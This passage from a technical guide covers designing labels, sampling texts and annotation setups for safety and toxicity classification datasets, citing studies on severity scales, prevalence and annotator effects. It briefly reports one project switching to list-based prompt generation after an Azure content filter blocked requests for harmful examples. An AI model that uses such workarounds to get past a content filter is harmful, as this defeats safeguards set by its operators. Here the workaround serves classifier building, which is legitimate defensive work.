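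This only works if the annotators' assignments overlap. Otherwise, there is no way to tell whether an annotator who gave low ratings was strict or saw only mild comments. Kennedy and colleagues gave each person 26 comments, six of them from a shared reference set, and planned for four people to rate each of the other comments.

Before collecting data, one study defined eight levels of speech about groups: supportive speech, counterspeech, neutral speech, bias, hostility, dehumanisation, violence and genocide. The final scores, based on ten items and several annotators per comment, had a reliability of 94%, which is enough to tell five or six levels apart. A dataset with only one question per axis should therefore probably have fewer than eight levels.

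The model also assumes that hatefulness is a single dimension and that annotators differ only in how strict they are. An annotator who is quick to notice racism but slow to notice sexism doesn't fit these assumptions. The correlations between the ten items ranged from 0.31 to 0.93, which suggests that some items fit the common scale better than others. The researchers used the model's fit, among other signs, to remove annotators who seemed to have given poor answers, which may also have removed some with unusual but sincere views.

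A continuous score lets users choose their own threshold. When Machlovi and colleagues added Measuring Hate Speech to their merged dataset, they counted every comment scoring above 0.5 as unsafe, which was 26.3% of the comments. Someone who wanted only the most hateful comments could raise the threshold without relabelling anything.

### How the range of a scale changes a model's ratings

Language models now do much of this rating, and their ratings depend on the numerical scale in the prompt. Jo and colleagues asked five models, including GPT 5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, to rate the same texts on 16 scales. Each scale had 3, 5, 11 or 21 points, allowed either whole numbers only or any number in the range, and either included negative numbers (such as −5 to +5) or did not (such as 0 to 10). The texts were 1,700 news sentences rated for political leaning, 5,000 film reviews rated for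 sentiment and 5,000 Civil Comments rated for toxicity.

To compare the ratings, the researchers converted them all to a scale from 0 to 1 by subtracting the original scale's minimum and dividing by its range. A 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 becomes (4 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.75. They also divided the new scale into thirds (low, middle and high), then compared pairs of scales that differed in only one respect.

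| What changed | Average shift in rating (0 to 1) | Texts that moved to another third |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of points | 0.098 | 18.2% |
| Whole numbers or any number | 0.098 | 19.2% |
| With or without negative numbers | 0.085 | 20.3% |

Some of this is rounding, because a three-point scale of whole numbers allows only 0, 0.5 or 1 once rescaled. Some of it is probably chance, because the models ran with sampling settings that can give different answers to the same prompt. The ranges are also not perfectly comparable, because among the scales without negative numbers, the shorter ones start at 1 and the longer ones at 0.

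These explanations don't account for the large differences between tasks. Depending on what changed, between 29% and 40% of the toxicity ratings moved to another third, compared with 8% to 10% for sentiment. Negative numbers had the largest effect on toxicity, probably because toxicity starts at zero, whereas sentiment has two opposite ends. The models seem to have used 0 to mean "not toxic" even when the scale went down to −5. If a model rates a mildly rude comment +2 on a scale from −5 to +5, the rating converts to 0.7, in the highest third. The equivalent rating on a scale from 0 to 10 would be 4, which converts to 0.4, in the middle third.

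A detailed rubric barely changed these shifts. The rubrics broke each property into parts for the model to rate, so anchors like Doshi's, which tie each level to a case, might still help. More reasoning helped slightly in the three open models, but the main experiment used every model at its lowest reasoning setting. For properties such as toxicity, Jo and colleagues recommend scales without negative numbers, where the lowest number means the property is absent. They also recommend repeating an analysis on at least one other scale. Someone merging two datasets that language models rated on different scales should re-rate a sample on a common scale, because converting the numbers doesn't make them comparable.

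### Severity scales in current use

Most safety scales have between three and five levels. PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of chatbot answers from Peking University, grades harm as minor, moderate or severe. Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety service rates text from 0 to 7 but by default returns only 0, 2, 4 or 6, which are ordered levels rather than measurements. Qwen3Guard, a guard model from Alibaba, has a "controversial" class between safe and unsafe for texts whose harmfulness depends on the context or the service's rules.

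*SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses five levels for 1.5 million examples, which consist of images, users' requests about them and chatbots' responses. The levels are safe core, safe-leaning disputed, boundary uncertain, unsafe-leaning disputed and unsafe core. Three guard models determine the levels for requests and responses. Qwen3Guard has three possible answers and the other two have two each, giving 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations. The researchers grouped these into the five levels by how often each combination occurred with an unsafe label in two existing datasets. A request or response can be safe core or unsafe core only if all three guards agree.

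Like the Civil Comments score, these levels mix severity with agreement. A mildly harmful request that all three guards flag is "unsafe core", while instructions for a poison that one guard fails to flag may be only "unsafe-leaning disputed". The levels are useful for finding texts to review, but a developer who wants the most dangerous texts can't rely on the top level alone.

Wang and colleagues trained guard models on these labels. The largest predicted the exact level for 71.5% of the test examples and was within one level for 96.6%, so about seven in eight of its mistakes were off by one level. (A model that always predicted the middle level would be within one level 60% of the time on an evenly balanced test set.) Annotators also had trouble with neighbouring levels. When they compared two examples from adjacent levels, they judged the higher-labelled one riskier 62% of the time, compared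 with 80% when the examples were at least two levels apart. Most of the other answers for adjacent levels were ties.

The model also gives a risk score from 0 to 100, calculated by averaging the five levels as if they were equally spaced. A text gets a 50 if the model assigns equal probability to "safe core" and "unsafe core", but also if it assigns all the probability to the middle level. A gap of a few points between two texts means very little, because in a check against human comparisons, the scores matched people's ordering only 34% of the time when the difference was less than 5 points. The match rose to 53% for differences of 5 to 15 points and 87% for differences of 15 to 30 points.

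### Middle and "unsure" answers

A middle answer can mean that a text is moderately bad (CMD's "mild" toxicity), that people's standards differ (mostly the case for Qwen3Guard's "controversial"), or that the annotator can't tell ("hard to say" in Civil Comments). If a schema uses one answer for all three, nobody can separate them later.

An "unsure" option helps when annotators lack information, such as the earlier messages in a conversation or the meaning of a slang word. Without it, they have to guess, and their guesses look the same as confident labels. But the option is only useful if somebody acts on the unsure answers, for instance by adding the missing context or asking an expert. The schema also has to specify how these answers affect the final label. If four of ten people rate a comment toxic, four choose "hard to say" and two choose "not toxic", the Civil Comments method gives a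 score of 0.4, the same as if the four unsure people had chosen "not toxic". Leaving out the unsure answers gives 4 / 6 = 0.67.

The choice can matter just as much for a model's output. Wang and colleagues tested Qwen3Guard on datasets with only safe and unsafe labels, first counting "controversial" as safe and then as unsafe. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, the F1 score for unsafe texts was 80.8% with "controversial" as safe and 68.2% with it as unsafe. On SafeRLHF, a set of chatbot answers, the score was higher with "controversial" as unsafe (69.9%) than as safe (64.3%). A middle class lets each service apply its own standard, but anyone reporting a single score has to state whether they counted that class as safe or unsafe.

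Annotators overuse a middle option when it is vague and quicker than making a decision, especially if they are paid per text. They put subtle and borderline texts there, and if the dataset's makers then drop those texts, only the easy cases remain. A classifier will do better on such a test set than on real messages. Wang and colleagues took a similar risk when they discarded every image that their two labelling models disagreed about.

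Annotators may be overusing "unsure" if one of them picks it far more often than others who see similar texts, or if an expert who rereads a sample can label most of it without difficulty. CMD's "neutral" sentiment is worth checking in the same way, because it covers 42% of the texts and annotators could have used it for mixed or unclear tone as well as for texts with no emotion. Asking annotators to pick a reason, such as "missing context" or "could be read two ways", makes "unsure" slower to choose and more useful afterwards.

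### The price of another level

Every level added at the top of a scale takes texts from a class that is usually already the rarest. Raza and colleagues report 1,915 high-harm texts in CMD. Suppose they had added an "extreme" level that took a fifth of those texts, and then a "catastrophic" level that took a fifth of the extreme ones. The last column of the table gives the imbalance ratio, here the number of low-harm texts divided by the number at the top level.

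| Harm scale | Texts at the top level | Of these, in the test set | Imbalance ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| low, medium, high | 1,915 | 383 | 7 |
| the same, plus extreme | 383 | 77 | 37 |
| the same, plus extreme and catastrophic | 77 | 15 | 184 |

The test column assumes that a fifth of the texts go to testing, as in the paper's split of 13,999 texts for training, 1,999 for development and 4,001 for testing. If a classifier catches one more or one fewer of the only 15 catastrophic texts in the test set, the share it catches changes by almost 7 percentage points.

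Labelling mistakes also do more damage in a small class. If annotators wrongly gave the top label to 0.5% of the other texts, they would add about 100 mistakes, more than the 77 texts that really were catastrophic. The same number of mistakes would be a minor problem among the 1,915 high-harm texts.

Splitting the bottom level has a much smaller downside. Dividing CMD's 14,151 low-harm texts into "none" and "low" would leave the high-harm class unchanged and give developers a set of harmless examples.

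A new level is worth adding if someone will treat its texts differently, for example by alerting a human moderator instead of only hiding a post. If annotators can tell the levels apart reliably, it makes sense to label more finely than the model needs, because developers can merge two levels before training but can't split one without relabelling its texts. A very rare top level may still be essential in a safety dataset, since it may contain the texts that matter most, but the dataset's makers will then have to look for more examples.

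## Collecting the texts

The choice of texts largely determines how many examples of each class a dataset contains. Annotators might mark 100 of 10,000 random tweets as abusive, but 9,000 of 10,000 angry tweets that contain swear words. Methods that find harmful text quickly also over-represent certain kinds of it, which affects what a classifier learns.

### Random sampling

In a random sample, every text in a collection has the same chance of selection, so the share of harmful texts in the sample is a fair estimate of their prevalence in the collection. The problem is how many texts people have to read. To find 500 positives (texts that carry the label), they need about 500 divided by the prevalence:

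| Prevalence | Random texts needed for 500 positives |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 5,000 |
| 1% | 50,000 |
| 0.1% | 500,000 |
| 0.01% | 5,000,000 |

Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018), in *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, estimate that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive, depending on the type of abuse. They had five crowdworkers judge each tweet and initially offered each worker 5 cents for every ten tweets. Even at that low rate, labelling 500,000 tweets would cost $12,500. An expert who spent 30 seconds on each tweet would need about two years of full-time work, almost all of it on harmless tweets.

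### Searching by keyword, topic or author

Searching for texts that are likely to be harmful is much cheaper. Davidson and colleagues collected about 25,000 tweets containing terms from a hate speech lexicon. According to Founta and colleagues, 77% of these were offensive and only 6% hateful, so hate speech was still a rare class. Waseem and Hovy searched for particular terms and users, and about a third of their 17,000 tweets were racist or sexist.

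Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019) showed in *Detection of Abusive Language* how such a search can inflate a classifier's scores. Many of Waseem and Hovy's sexist tweets were about women commentating on football, so "commentator" and "football" were among the words most strongly associated with abuse. Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on this dataset and ran it on 500 other tweets that mentioned football or sport. It marked 70% of them as abusive, but at most about 5% were.

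The search also brought in a few prolific authors. More than 70% of the sexist tweets came from two accounts, and 99% of the racist ones came from one. A classifier could therefore do well by recognising these people's style or favourite subjects. When Wiegand and colleagues tested their classifier on other tweets from the same dataset, its average F1 was 0.80. The score fell to 0.75 when they removed 25 topic words such as "football", and to between 0.53 and 0.62 on five other datasets. By contrast, a classifier trained on Founta and colleagues' tweets, most of which came from a random sample, scored 0.85 on comments from Wikipedia.

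These datasets also differ in where the texts came from. In *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, Razo and Kübler (2020) therefore compared sampling methods within one collection, then repeated the test on another. They drew samples of 20,000 comments, either at random or by searching for topic words such as "immigration" and "feminism".

| Collection | Sample | Abusive comments | F1 for abusive comments |
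| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia | random | 9.5% | 0.66 |
| | topic words | 6.2% | 0.52 |
| Civil Comments | random | 8.1% | 0.34 |
| | topic words | 9.3% | 0.29 |
| | "Trump" only | 13.6% | 0.39 |

The broad topic search made abuse harder to detect in both collections, and on Wikipedia it found less abuse than random sampling. Results differed more between the collections than between the sampling methods, so Razo and Kübler conclude that the source of the texts can matter more than how people sample them. The two collections also used different labelling methods, which may explain part of the gap. The experiment does not address the author problem, because Razo and Kübler searched only by topic.

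As remedies, Wiegand and colleagues suggest limiting the number of texts from each author and adding random texts that contain the suspicious words. Most random tweets about football are harmless, so adding them weakens the link between football and abuse. A similar link can form between abuse and the names of groups of people.

### Boosting a random sample

Founta and colleagues mixed 70,000 random tweets with 10,000 that were more likely to be abusive. Each of the 10,000 had a strongly negative sentiment score and contained at least one word from a list of offensive terms. Both checks are automatic, so they add little to the cost.

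To measure the effect, the researchers pooled 10,000 random tweets with the 10,000 boosted ones. Almost half of the pooled labels were abusive or hateful, with only about 4% coming from the random tweets. If both figures are shares of the pooled total, about 8% of the random tweets and 90% of the boosted ones were abusive or hateful. In the full dataset of 80,000 tweets, those rates would give 14,600 abusive or hateful tweets, or 18%, which is close to the published 18.5%. The 8% rate is higher than the researchers' estimate for Twitter, perhaps partly because they had already removed spam, retweets and tweets in other languages.

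At a rate of 90%, finding 500 positives takes about 560 tweets and costs $14 instead of $12,500. But every boosted tweet has an offensive word and a negative tone, so this method would miss both the polite stereotype about maths and the advice to stop taking insulin. Wiegand and colleagues found words from a lexicon of abusive terms in 76% of the abusive tweets in this dataset, compared with 44% in Waseem and Hovy's. They note that obvious abuse may be more common on social media, or easier for annotators to spot. A developer who wants a classifier to catch subtle abuse still needs another way to find examples.

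### Letting a classifier choose

Instead of using a word list, the dataset's makers can score a large collection with an existing classifier and label the highest-scoring texts. This takes little work if they already have a suitable classifier, but any kind of harm that it fails to detect will be missing from the new dataset.

Scores can also reduce the number of texts that people need to annotate. For *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected 10,166 messages that people had sent to Vicuna, an open chatbot. They labelled a message non-toxic without human annotation if Perspective API gave it a toxicity score below about 0.04, which saved about 60% of the work. In a trial, this filter missed one of 48 toxic messages, but with so few examples, the true share it misses could be as high as 11%.

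Active learning, the loop that produced the labels in CMD's source corpus, can also use a model to choose which texts people label next. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, used this method to build OpenAI's moderation system:

1. The current model scores a large random batch of texts from OpenAI's services.
2. The researchers select some texts at random, some with high scores and some with scores near 0.5, where the model is least certain.
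3. People label the selected texts, and the researchers train a new model with them.

In an experiment, they ran three rounds, each time scoring 500,000 texts and selecting about 2,000. They compared the results with random selection:

| Label | Random selection | Active learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any undesired category | 3.4% | about 40% |
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% |
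| Hateful threats or calls for violence | 0.03% | 0.67% |

Active learning yielded 22 times as many hateful threats, but they were still rare. If these shares apply to all 6,000 or so selected texts, the researchers found about 40 threats instead of two. The new labels improved the model in every category. The method requires repeated rounds of labelling and access to real traffic, and the class counts depend on which texts each version of the model flagged or was uncertain about.

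A year later, Lin and colleagues tested OpenAI's moderation service on ToxicChat. Of the messages it flagged, 84% were toxic, but it found only 12% of the toxic messages. It missed some because OpenAI's categories did not include general toxicity. It also missed most jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into breaking its rules. Lin and colleagues trained a much smaller model on half of ToxicChat, and it found 69% of the toxic messages in the other half. Active learning can only select from the texts available to it, so a developer launching a new kind of product will probably need to sample that product's traffic as well.

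### Keeping a weight for each text

Dataset makers can oversample harmful texts and still estimate their prevalence in the original collection if they record each text's chance of selection. They weight each text by one divided by that chance, so a text with a 1 in 200 chance of selection counts as 200 texts.

Suppose a collection has a million comments, and a classifier gives 10,000 of them a high score. In this invented example, the makers label half of the high-scoring comments and 1 in 200 of the others:

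| Score | Comments in collection | Comments labelled | Weight | Positives found | Estimated positives in collection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2 | 400 | 800 |
| Low | 990,000 | 4,950 | 200 | 1 | 200 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 9,950 | | 401 | 1,000 |

The estimated prevalence is 1,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.1%. Without the weights, it would appear to be 401 / 9,950 = 4%. A random sample of the same size would contain only about ten positives.

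The estimate is sensitive to the low-scoring group, and would have risen by 20% if annotators had found two positives there instead of one. But leaving the group out would hide every harmful comment that the classifier missed, and a classifier can miss many. For *A large-scale crowd-sourced analysis of abuse against women journalists and politicians*, Delisle, Kalaitzis and colleagues (2019) worked with Amnesty International on tweets that mentioned 778 women. They selected 215,000 tweets at random and 60,000 with the help of a classifier, and kept weights for both groups. Judged against volunteers' labels, the classifier had found only 25% of the abusive tweets.

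Pinterest uses a version of this method every day. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company gives each post a chance of selection proportional to its views multiplied by its risk score. A language model labels the selected posts, and Pinterest weights the labels to estimate the share of views that went to posts breaking a rule. In three policy areas, using the risk score increased the share of violations in the sample by 6 to 11 times.

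Favouring high-scoring posts too strongly can make the estimate less precise. In a simulation, using the risk score made the estimate's margin of error 46% narrower. Raising the score to the fourth power, which favours high-scoring posts far more strongly, made the margin almost three times as wide as using the plain score. The few low-scoring posts in the sample then have very large weights, so the estimate depends heavily on which ones were drawn. A less accurate classifier also widened the margin, by up to 63%, but did not bias the estimate.

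Weights can't correct labelling mistakes. Suppose 0.1% of a million posts break a rule, and the labeller catches 90% of them but also flags 0.1% of the harmless posts. It will flag 900 real violations and 999 harmless posts, so the measured prevalence will be 0.19%, almost twice the true figure. Dobi and colleagues give a standard correction:

true prevalence = (measured prevalence − f) / (r − f)

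Here, r is the share of violations that the labeller catches, and f is the share of harmless posts that it wrongly flags. With the right values, the formula returns 0.1%. If someone takes f to be 0.15% when it is really 0.1%, the formula returns 0.04% instead. People may have to check tens of thousands of harmless posts to estimate f well enough.

Raza and colleagues chose CMD's texts to cover a range of risks, so its class counts are not estimates of prevalence. Its 13% share of highly toxic texts is weak evidence of how common such text is in news or online comments.

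### Prevalence in chatbot traffic

Researchers have measured unsafe text in several collections of real conversations. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) contains a million conversations with 25 models on a public website. *WildChat* (2024) contains ChatGPT conversations from people who received free access in return for sharing their logs. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) contains 142,808 conversations with five chatbots that users had shared through public links. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for a few specific risks in ChatGPT's overall traffic.

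| Traffic | What the figure covers | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna demo, 2023 | users' first messages labelled toxic | 7.1% |
| Website with 25 models | conversations with a message flagged by OpenAI's moderation service | 5% |
| ChatGPT with free access | user messages flagged by either of two detectors | 10.5% |
| Publicly shared chats, five chatbots | user messages flagged by OpenAI's moderation service | 2.9% |
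| All ChatGPT traffic, 2025 | messages with signs of suicidal thoughts or intent | 0.05% |
| All ChatGPT traffic, 2025 | messages with possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.01% |

The low figure for publicly shared chats may reflect which chats people choose to share, rather than people having become more polite. When Yan and colleagues compared results from OpenAI's moderation service alone, the figure for WildChat was 6.05%, about twice the figure for their shared chats. Of the user messages that the service flagged in WildChat, 89% were sexual, and people are probably less likely to share such conversations publicly.

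Detectors also miss harmful messages. OpenAI's service found so few of the toxic messages in ToxicChat that using it to measure prevalence would have given about 1% instead of 7.1%. The service has changed since then, but the number of flagged messages still depends on the detector as well as on how many messages are harmful.

Specific dangers are much rarer than toxicity in general. If 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal thoughts, finding 500 of them would take about a million random messages. Finding 500 with signs of psychosis or mania would take about five million if the rate is 0.01%. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change such estimates considerably. Even so, low rates can represent many people. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is over a million people at ChatGPT's mid-2025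 level of 700 million weekly users.

Prevalence also depends on whether researchers count messages, conversations or people. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) found that about one in five real health conversations in four countries contained a response rated unsafe, but most users had at least one such conversation. This difference is to be expected, because if each conversation has an independent 20% chance of an unsafe response, someone with five conversations has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of at least one.

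Broad definitions can produce very high prevalence figures. In *Safety Nudges* (2026), an auditing model checked 6,674 chatbot responses to 45 participants for a wide range of problems and flagged 44% of the responses. Dataset makers who want realistic class counts therefore need a prevalence figure that matches their own definition, unit of analysis and users.

### Written and machine-generated examples

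When real examples are too rare or too private to collect, people can write them. This takes skilled writers, but they can produce as many examples of each class as the dataset needs. For *AlbanianLLMSafety*, Zaghouani, Aldous and Fejzullaj (2026) aimed for about 200 prompts in each of 11 categories. Self-harm makes up 13% of the resulting 2,951 prompts, which reflects this plan rather than how often people write about self-harm.

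The instructions also required every prompt to fit clearly into one category. Real messages can fit several categories or be hard to classify, so a model may do better on these prompts than on real messages. The prompts are in standard Albanian and don't systematically cover dialects or slang.

Language models can write examples much faster, but many refuse to produce harmful text. *Baszta* (2026), which describes a Polish safety classifier, tried to generate harmful requests with an OpenAI model on Microsoft's Azure service. For one category, the content filter let through only 14 of 200 requests. *Baszta* then switched to a program that combined verbs, targets, actions and contexts from lists. This avoids the filter, but a classifier trained on the results can learn the sentence template instead of the harm.

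Machine-written prompts also tend to differ from real ones. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes them as too grammatical, too explicit and often longer than requested. A classifier trained on them may learn to recognise this style. To reduce the problem, HaloGuard's developers based the length, tone and vocabulary of their examples on real prompts, and wrote both harmful and harmless examples in the same styles.

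Machine-written text can also have a narrower vocabulary. Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *So let's replace this phrase with insult...*, used language models, modified so they wouldn't refuse, to turn neutral sentences and negative film reviews into toxic text. The human-written data contained 390 different insults, compared with 293 to 386 in the machine-written sets. One model used a single swear word 15,413 times, while the most common one in the human data appeared 6,080 times.

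The researchers then trained models to make toxic sentences polite, and scored them on removing toxicity, keeping the meaning and writing fluently. Training on machine-written toxic versions of the neutral sentences lowered the combined score by 5% to 11% compared with human data. Training on the film reviews lowered it by 25% to 33%. Pletenev and colleagues blame the limited vocabulary, but this probably explains only part of the drop. One of the film review sets had 386 different insults, almost as many as the human data, but training on it still lowered the score by 30%. The reviews also differed in subject from the test sentences.

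Other results on synthetic text are more encouraging. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) used language models to rewrite 200 harmful posts from 4chan and kept the 184 rewrites that a detector still classified as harmful. It found no significant difference between how models handled these and the originals. The rewrites kept the subjects and meaning of real posts, which text written from scratch may not do. *ToxiGAN* (2026) also reports that carefully guided synthetic examples can be as useful as real ones when a classifier has little training data.

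Human-written text can also be a poor match. Lin and colleagues trained classifiers on older datasets and tested them on ToxicChat. The one trained on ToxiGen, a large machine-generated dataset, had an F1 of 0.31, and the one trained on human comments from Jigsaw had 0.28. A classifier trained on real chatbot messages had 0.72. Here, the difference between comments and chatbot requests seems to have mattered more than who wrote the text.

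Style can also cause problems in CMD, because its volunteers wrote a harmless version of each unsafe text. If a developer adds these rewrites to the benign class, a classifier may learn to recognise the volunteers' careful wording and treat ordinary, clumsy messages as unsafe. A developer who records whether each text is original, rewritten or machine-generated can test for this, for example by checking the classifier on harmless originals alone.

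## How the task and the annotators change the labels

Two teams can label the same texts with the same definitions and levels and still get different class counts. One reason is that they may use different instruments. The instrument is everything an annotator sees, including the instructions, question order and screen layout, or the prompt if the annotator is a language model. Another reason is that the annotators themselves may differ.

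### Screen layout and question order

In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) tested five screen layouts on 3,000 tweets from Davidson and colleagues' dataset. The 917 annotators, all US crowdworkers, decided whether each tweet contained hate speech and whether it contained offensive language. They all read the same definitions and examples, and the researchers assigned each person to a layout at random. Three people labelled each tweet in each layout.

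| Layout | Hate speech | Offensive language |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| Hate speech for all the tweets, then offensive language for all | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| Offensive language for all the tweets, then hate speech for all | 31.8% | 59.0% |

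The highest figure for hate speech is a quarter higher than the lowest. If a new layout had the same effect on CMD's high-harm class, the class would grow from 1,915 texts to about 2,400 without any change to the texts or the schema.

Annotators who answered both questions on one screen gave the fewest positive labels of either kind. Kern and colleagues suspect that this layout is the most common in practice, because it takes the fewest clicks. Some annotators may have ticked one box and moved on, although they could tick both. Seeing the two labels together may also have made people distinguish them more sharply. The experiment can't separate these explanations. It also can't show whether button order mattered, since hate speech always came first.

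In the last two layouts, annotators answered one question for up to 50 tweets, then the other question for the same tweets. They chose each label less often when it came second, and the researchers suspect that they were tired or bored by then. Distressing text may make this worse. In *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023), one crowdworker said that labelling hate speech was so exhausting that they had to leave the computer about every half hour. Another said that their answer might depend on their mood. Interviews can't show how many labels change for these reasons, but dataset makers can find out by showing each annotator a few of the same texts early and late in a session.

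Kern and colleagues report that Beck and colleagues (2022) had found a larger effect of question order. Beck's annotators labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when asked about hate speech first and 39.3% when asked about it second. The share labelled as offensive language barely changed, at 33.8% when that question came first and 35.4% when it came second, so asking a question first doesn't always get more positive answers.

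Annotators using different layouts can also produce similar totals while labelling individual tweets differently. In Kern and colleagues' two layouts with separate screens for each tweet, the totals for offensive language were almost identical, but Krippendorff's alpha between the majority labels was only 0.73. For hate speech, alpha between pairs of layouts ranged from 0.48 to 0.60. Different people worked on each layout, so some of this disagreement would probably have appeared even with identical layouts.

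The researchers then trained a separate version of BERT, a small language model often used for classification, on the labels from each of the five layouts. They tested all five versions on the pooled labels for 750 other tweets, using balanced accuracy, which is the average of a model's accuracy on the positives and on the negatives. The scores ranged from 0.77 to 0.80 for offensive language and from 0.68 to 0.70 for hate speech. Despite these small gaps, the models often disagreed about individual tweets, with an alpha between 0.75 and 0.84 for hate speech. Models did not do better on test labels from their own layout, so they don't seem to have learned five distinct standards. However, every hate speech model's score rose or fell depending on which layout supplied the test labels.

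No layout was clearly the best, and Kern and colleagues suggest using several. Dataset makers who do this should assign layouts at random and store the layout with each label, so that they can measure how layout affects the labels.

Follow-up questions can also tempt annotators to choose answers that avoid them. Kern and colleagues note that people answering surveys sometimes give false answers to avoid extra work. In CMD, an annotator who found a text unsafe also had to mark the offending words and write a harmless version, so "safe" was the quicker answer. Schouten and colleagues' question tree also lets annotators finish early by giving certain answers. One way to remove the temptation is to collect the first answer for a whole batch of texts before annotators learn that some answers lead to more questions.

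### The same tweets in front of language models

Language models' labels also depend on the task design, even though models don't get tired. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven models, including GPT-5.4, Llama 4 and Mistral Large 3, label the same 3,000 tweets. They used 12 task designs with the same definitions. The designs differed in whether they asked for the two labels in separate prompts or together in either order, presented one tweet or six at a time, and asked for a confidence score. Each model labelled the tweets three times with each design.

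Repeating a design gave very similar labels, with a median kappa of 0.91, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Changing the design while keeping the model lowered the median to 0.76. A developer who checks a model by rerunning the same prompt would therefore miss this drop in agreement.

Across all 84 combinations of model and design, the share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%. Much of this variation comes from the choice of model, since model averages ranged from 18.6% for GPT-5.4 to 39.8% for GPT-4o-mini. The table shows the average effect of each design choice, in percentage points.

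| Change to the design | Offensive language | Hate speech |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both labels in one prompt, offensive language first | +2.7 | +2.3 |
| Both labels in one prompt, hate speech first | +1.1 | −0.7 |
| Asking for a confidence score | +2.3 | −1.0 |
| Six tweets at a time | −5.9 | +1.8 |

These averages are a poor guide to how any single model will label tweets. Presenting six tweets at a time raised the rate of hate speech labels by 11 percentage points for the small version of Llama 3.1 and lowered it by 4 points for the large one. Batches are attractive because they cut the cost by about three-quarters.

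Reiter and colleagues compared how much models' results varied across designs with how much human annotators' results varied across Kern and colleagues' five layouts. They left out the designs that asked for confidence scores, because the human annotators never gave any. The standard deviation (roughly, how far results typically lie from their average) was 4.6 points for models and 3.3 for people on offensive language, and 5.1 and 2.7 on hate speech. The designs and layouts were not the same, so the exact ratios (1.4 and 1.9) mean little, but a trial with human annotators clearly can't replace a trial with the model. Asking about offensive language and hate speech together lowered people's rate of offensive labels by about 6 points and raised the models' rate by 1 to 3 points.

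Prevalence estimates are highly uncertain. With 3,000 tweets, the usual margin of error for the hate speech rate is plus or minus 1.7 percentage points. It rose to 17.7 points when Reiter and colleagues included the variation from repeated runs, designs and models. Labelling more tweets with the same prompt would reduce only the 1.7-point margin.

Confidence scores help a little in finding labels that depend on the prompt. The researchers compared tweets whose offensive-language label changed between designs with tweets whose label stayed the same. In 93% of pairs, GPT-5.4 was less confident about the tweet whose label changed, but for GPT-4o-mini the figure was only 71%. A developer could use such scores to pick texts for human review. However, asking for the scores changes the labels, and the models' average confidence in their offensive-language labels fell by 6.6 points when the same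 tweets were labelled in batches, so a cut-off that works for one prompt may not work for another. It is safer to label a sample with at least two reasonable prompts and check how much the class counts change.

### Written rules or personal opinions

Dataset makers also have to decide how much annotators should use their own judgement. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish *prescriptive* annotation, which applies one written rule, as a company does when it enforces its content policy, from *descriptive* annotation, which records people's differing views, as a survey does.

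Annotators for a prescriptive dataset need training, detailed guidelines with worked examples and decisions on borderline cases, and enough time to look things up. If they disagree, either someone has made a mistake or the guidelines have a gap, and the makers should find out which. For a descriptive dataset, the instructions should ask for a personal opinion without hinting at the right answer. The makers have to decide whose opinions they want, recruit enough of those people for each text and keep every rating. An annotator who often disagrees with the others may need retraining in a prescriptive project, but in a descriptive project may hold opinions that the dataset is meant to record.

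Röttger and colleagues tested the difference with 200 tweets and 60 annotators, whom they randomly split into three groups of 20.

| Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | none | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

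In the last group, a formal-sounding question and a short definition did not improve agreement. These annotators seem to have relied on their own opinions, as the first group did. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (Sang and Stanton, 2021) describes an experiment by Ross and colleagues with a similar result. Annotators who saw Twitter's definition of hateful conduct partly adopted it, but Krippendorff's alpha was still only 0.29. A dataset with a short definition and three annotators per text may therefore have neither a consistent rule nor enough annotators to measure the range of opinion.

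Annotators can agree perfectly while applying a bad rule. If the guidelines said that flattering stereotypes were harmless, a classifier trained on their labels would miss them all. Written rules at least let outsiders see and criticise the standard, but they never cover every case. Facebook's moderators had 300 pages of guidelines in 2021, according to Röttger and colleagues, and would still have met posts that the guidelines didn't settle.

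CMD is mostly prescriptive, but its definition of sentiment had gaps, so annotators relied on their own ideas of it. A schema can have a different aim for each axis, as long as its makers choose each aim deliberately and tell the annotators.

### Showing or hiding the conversation

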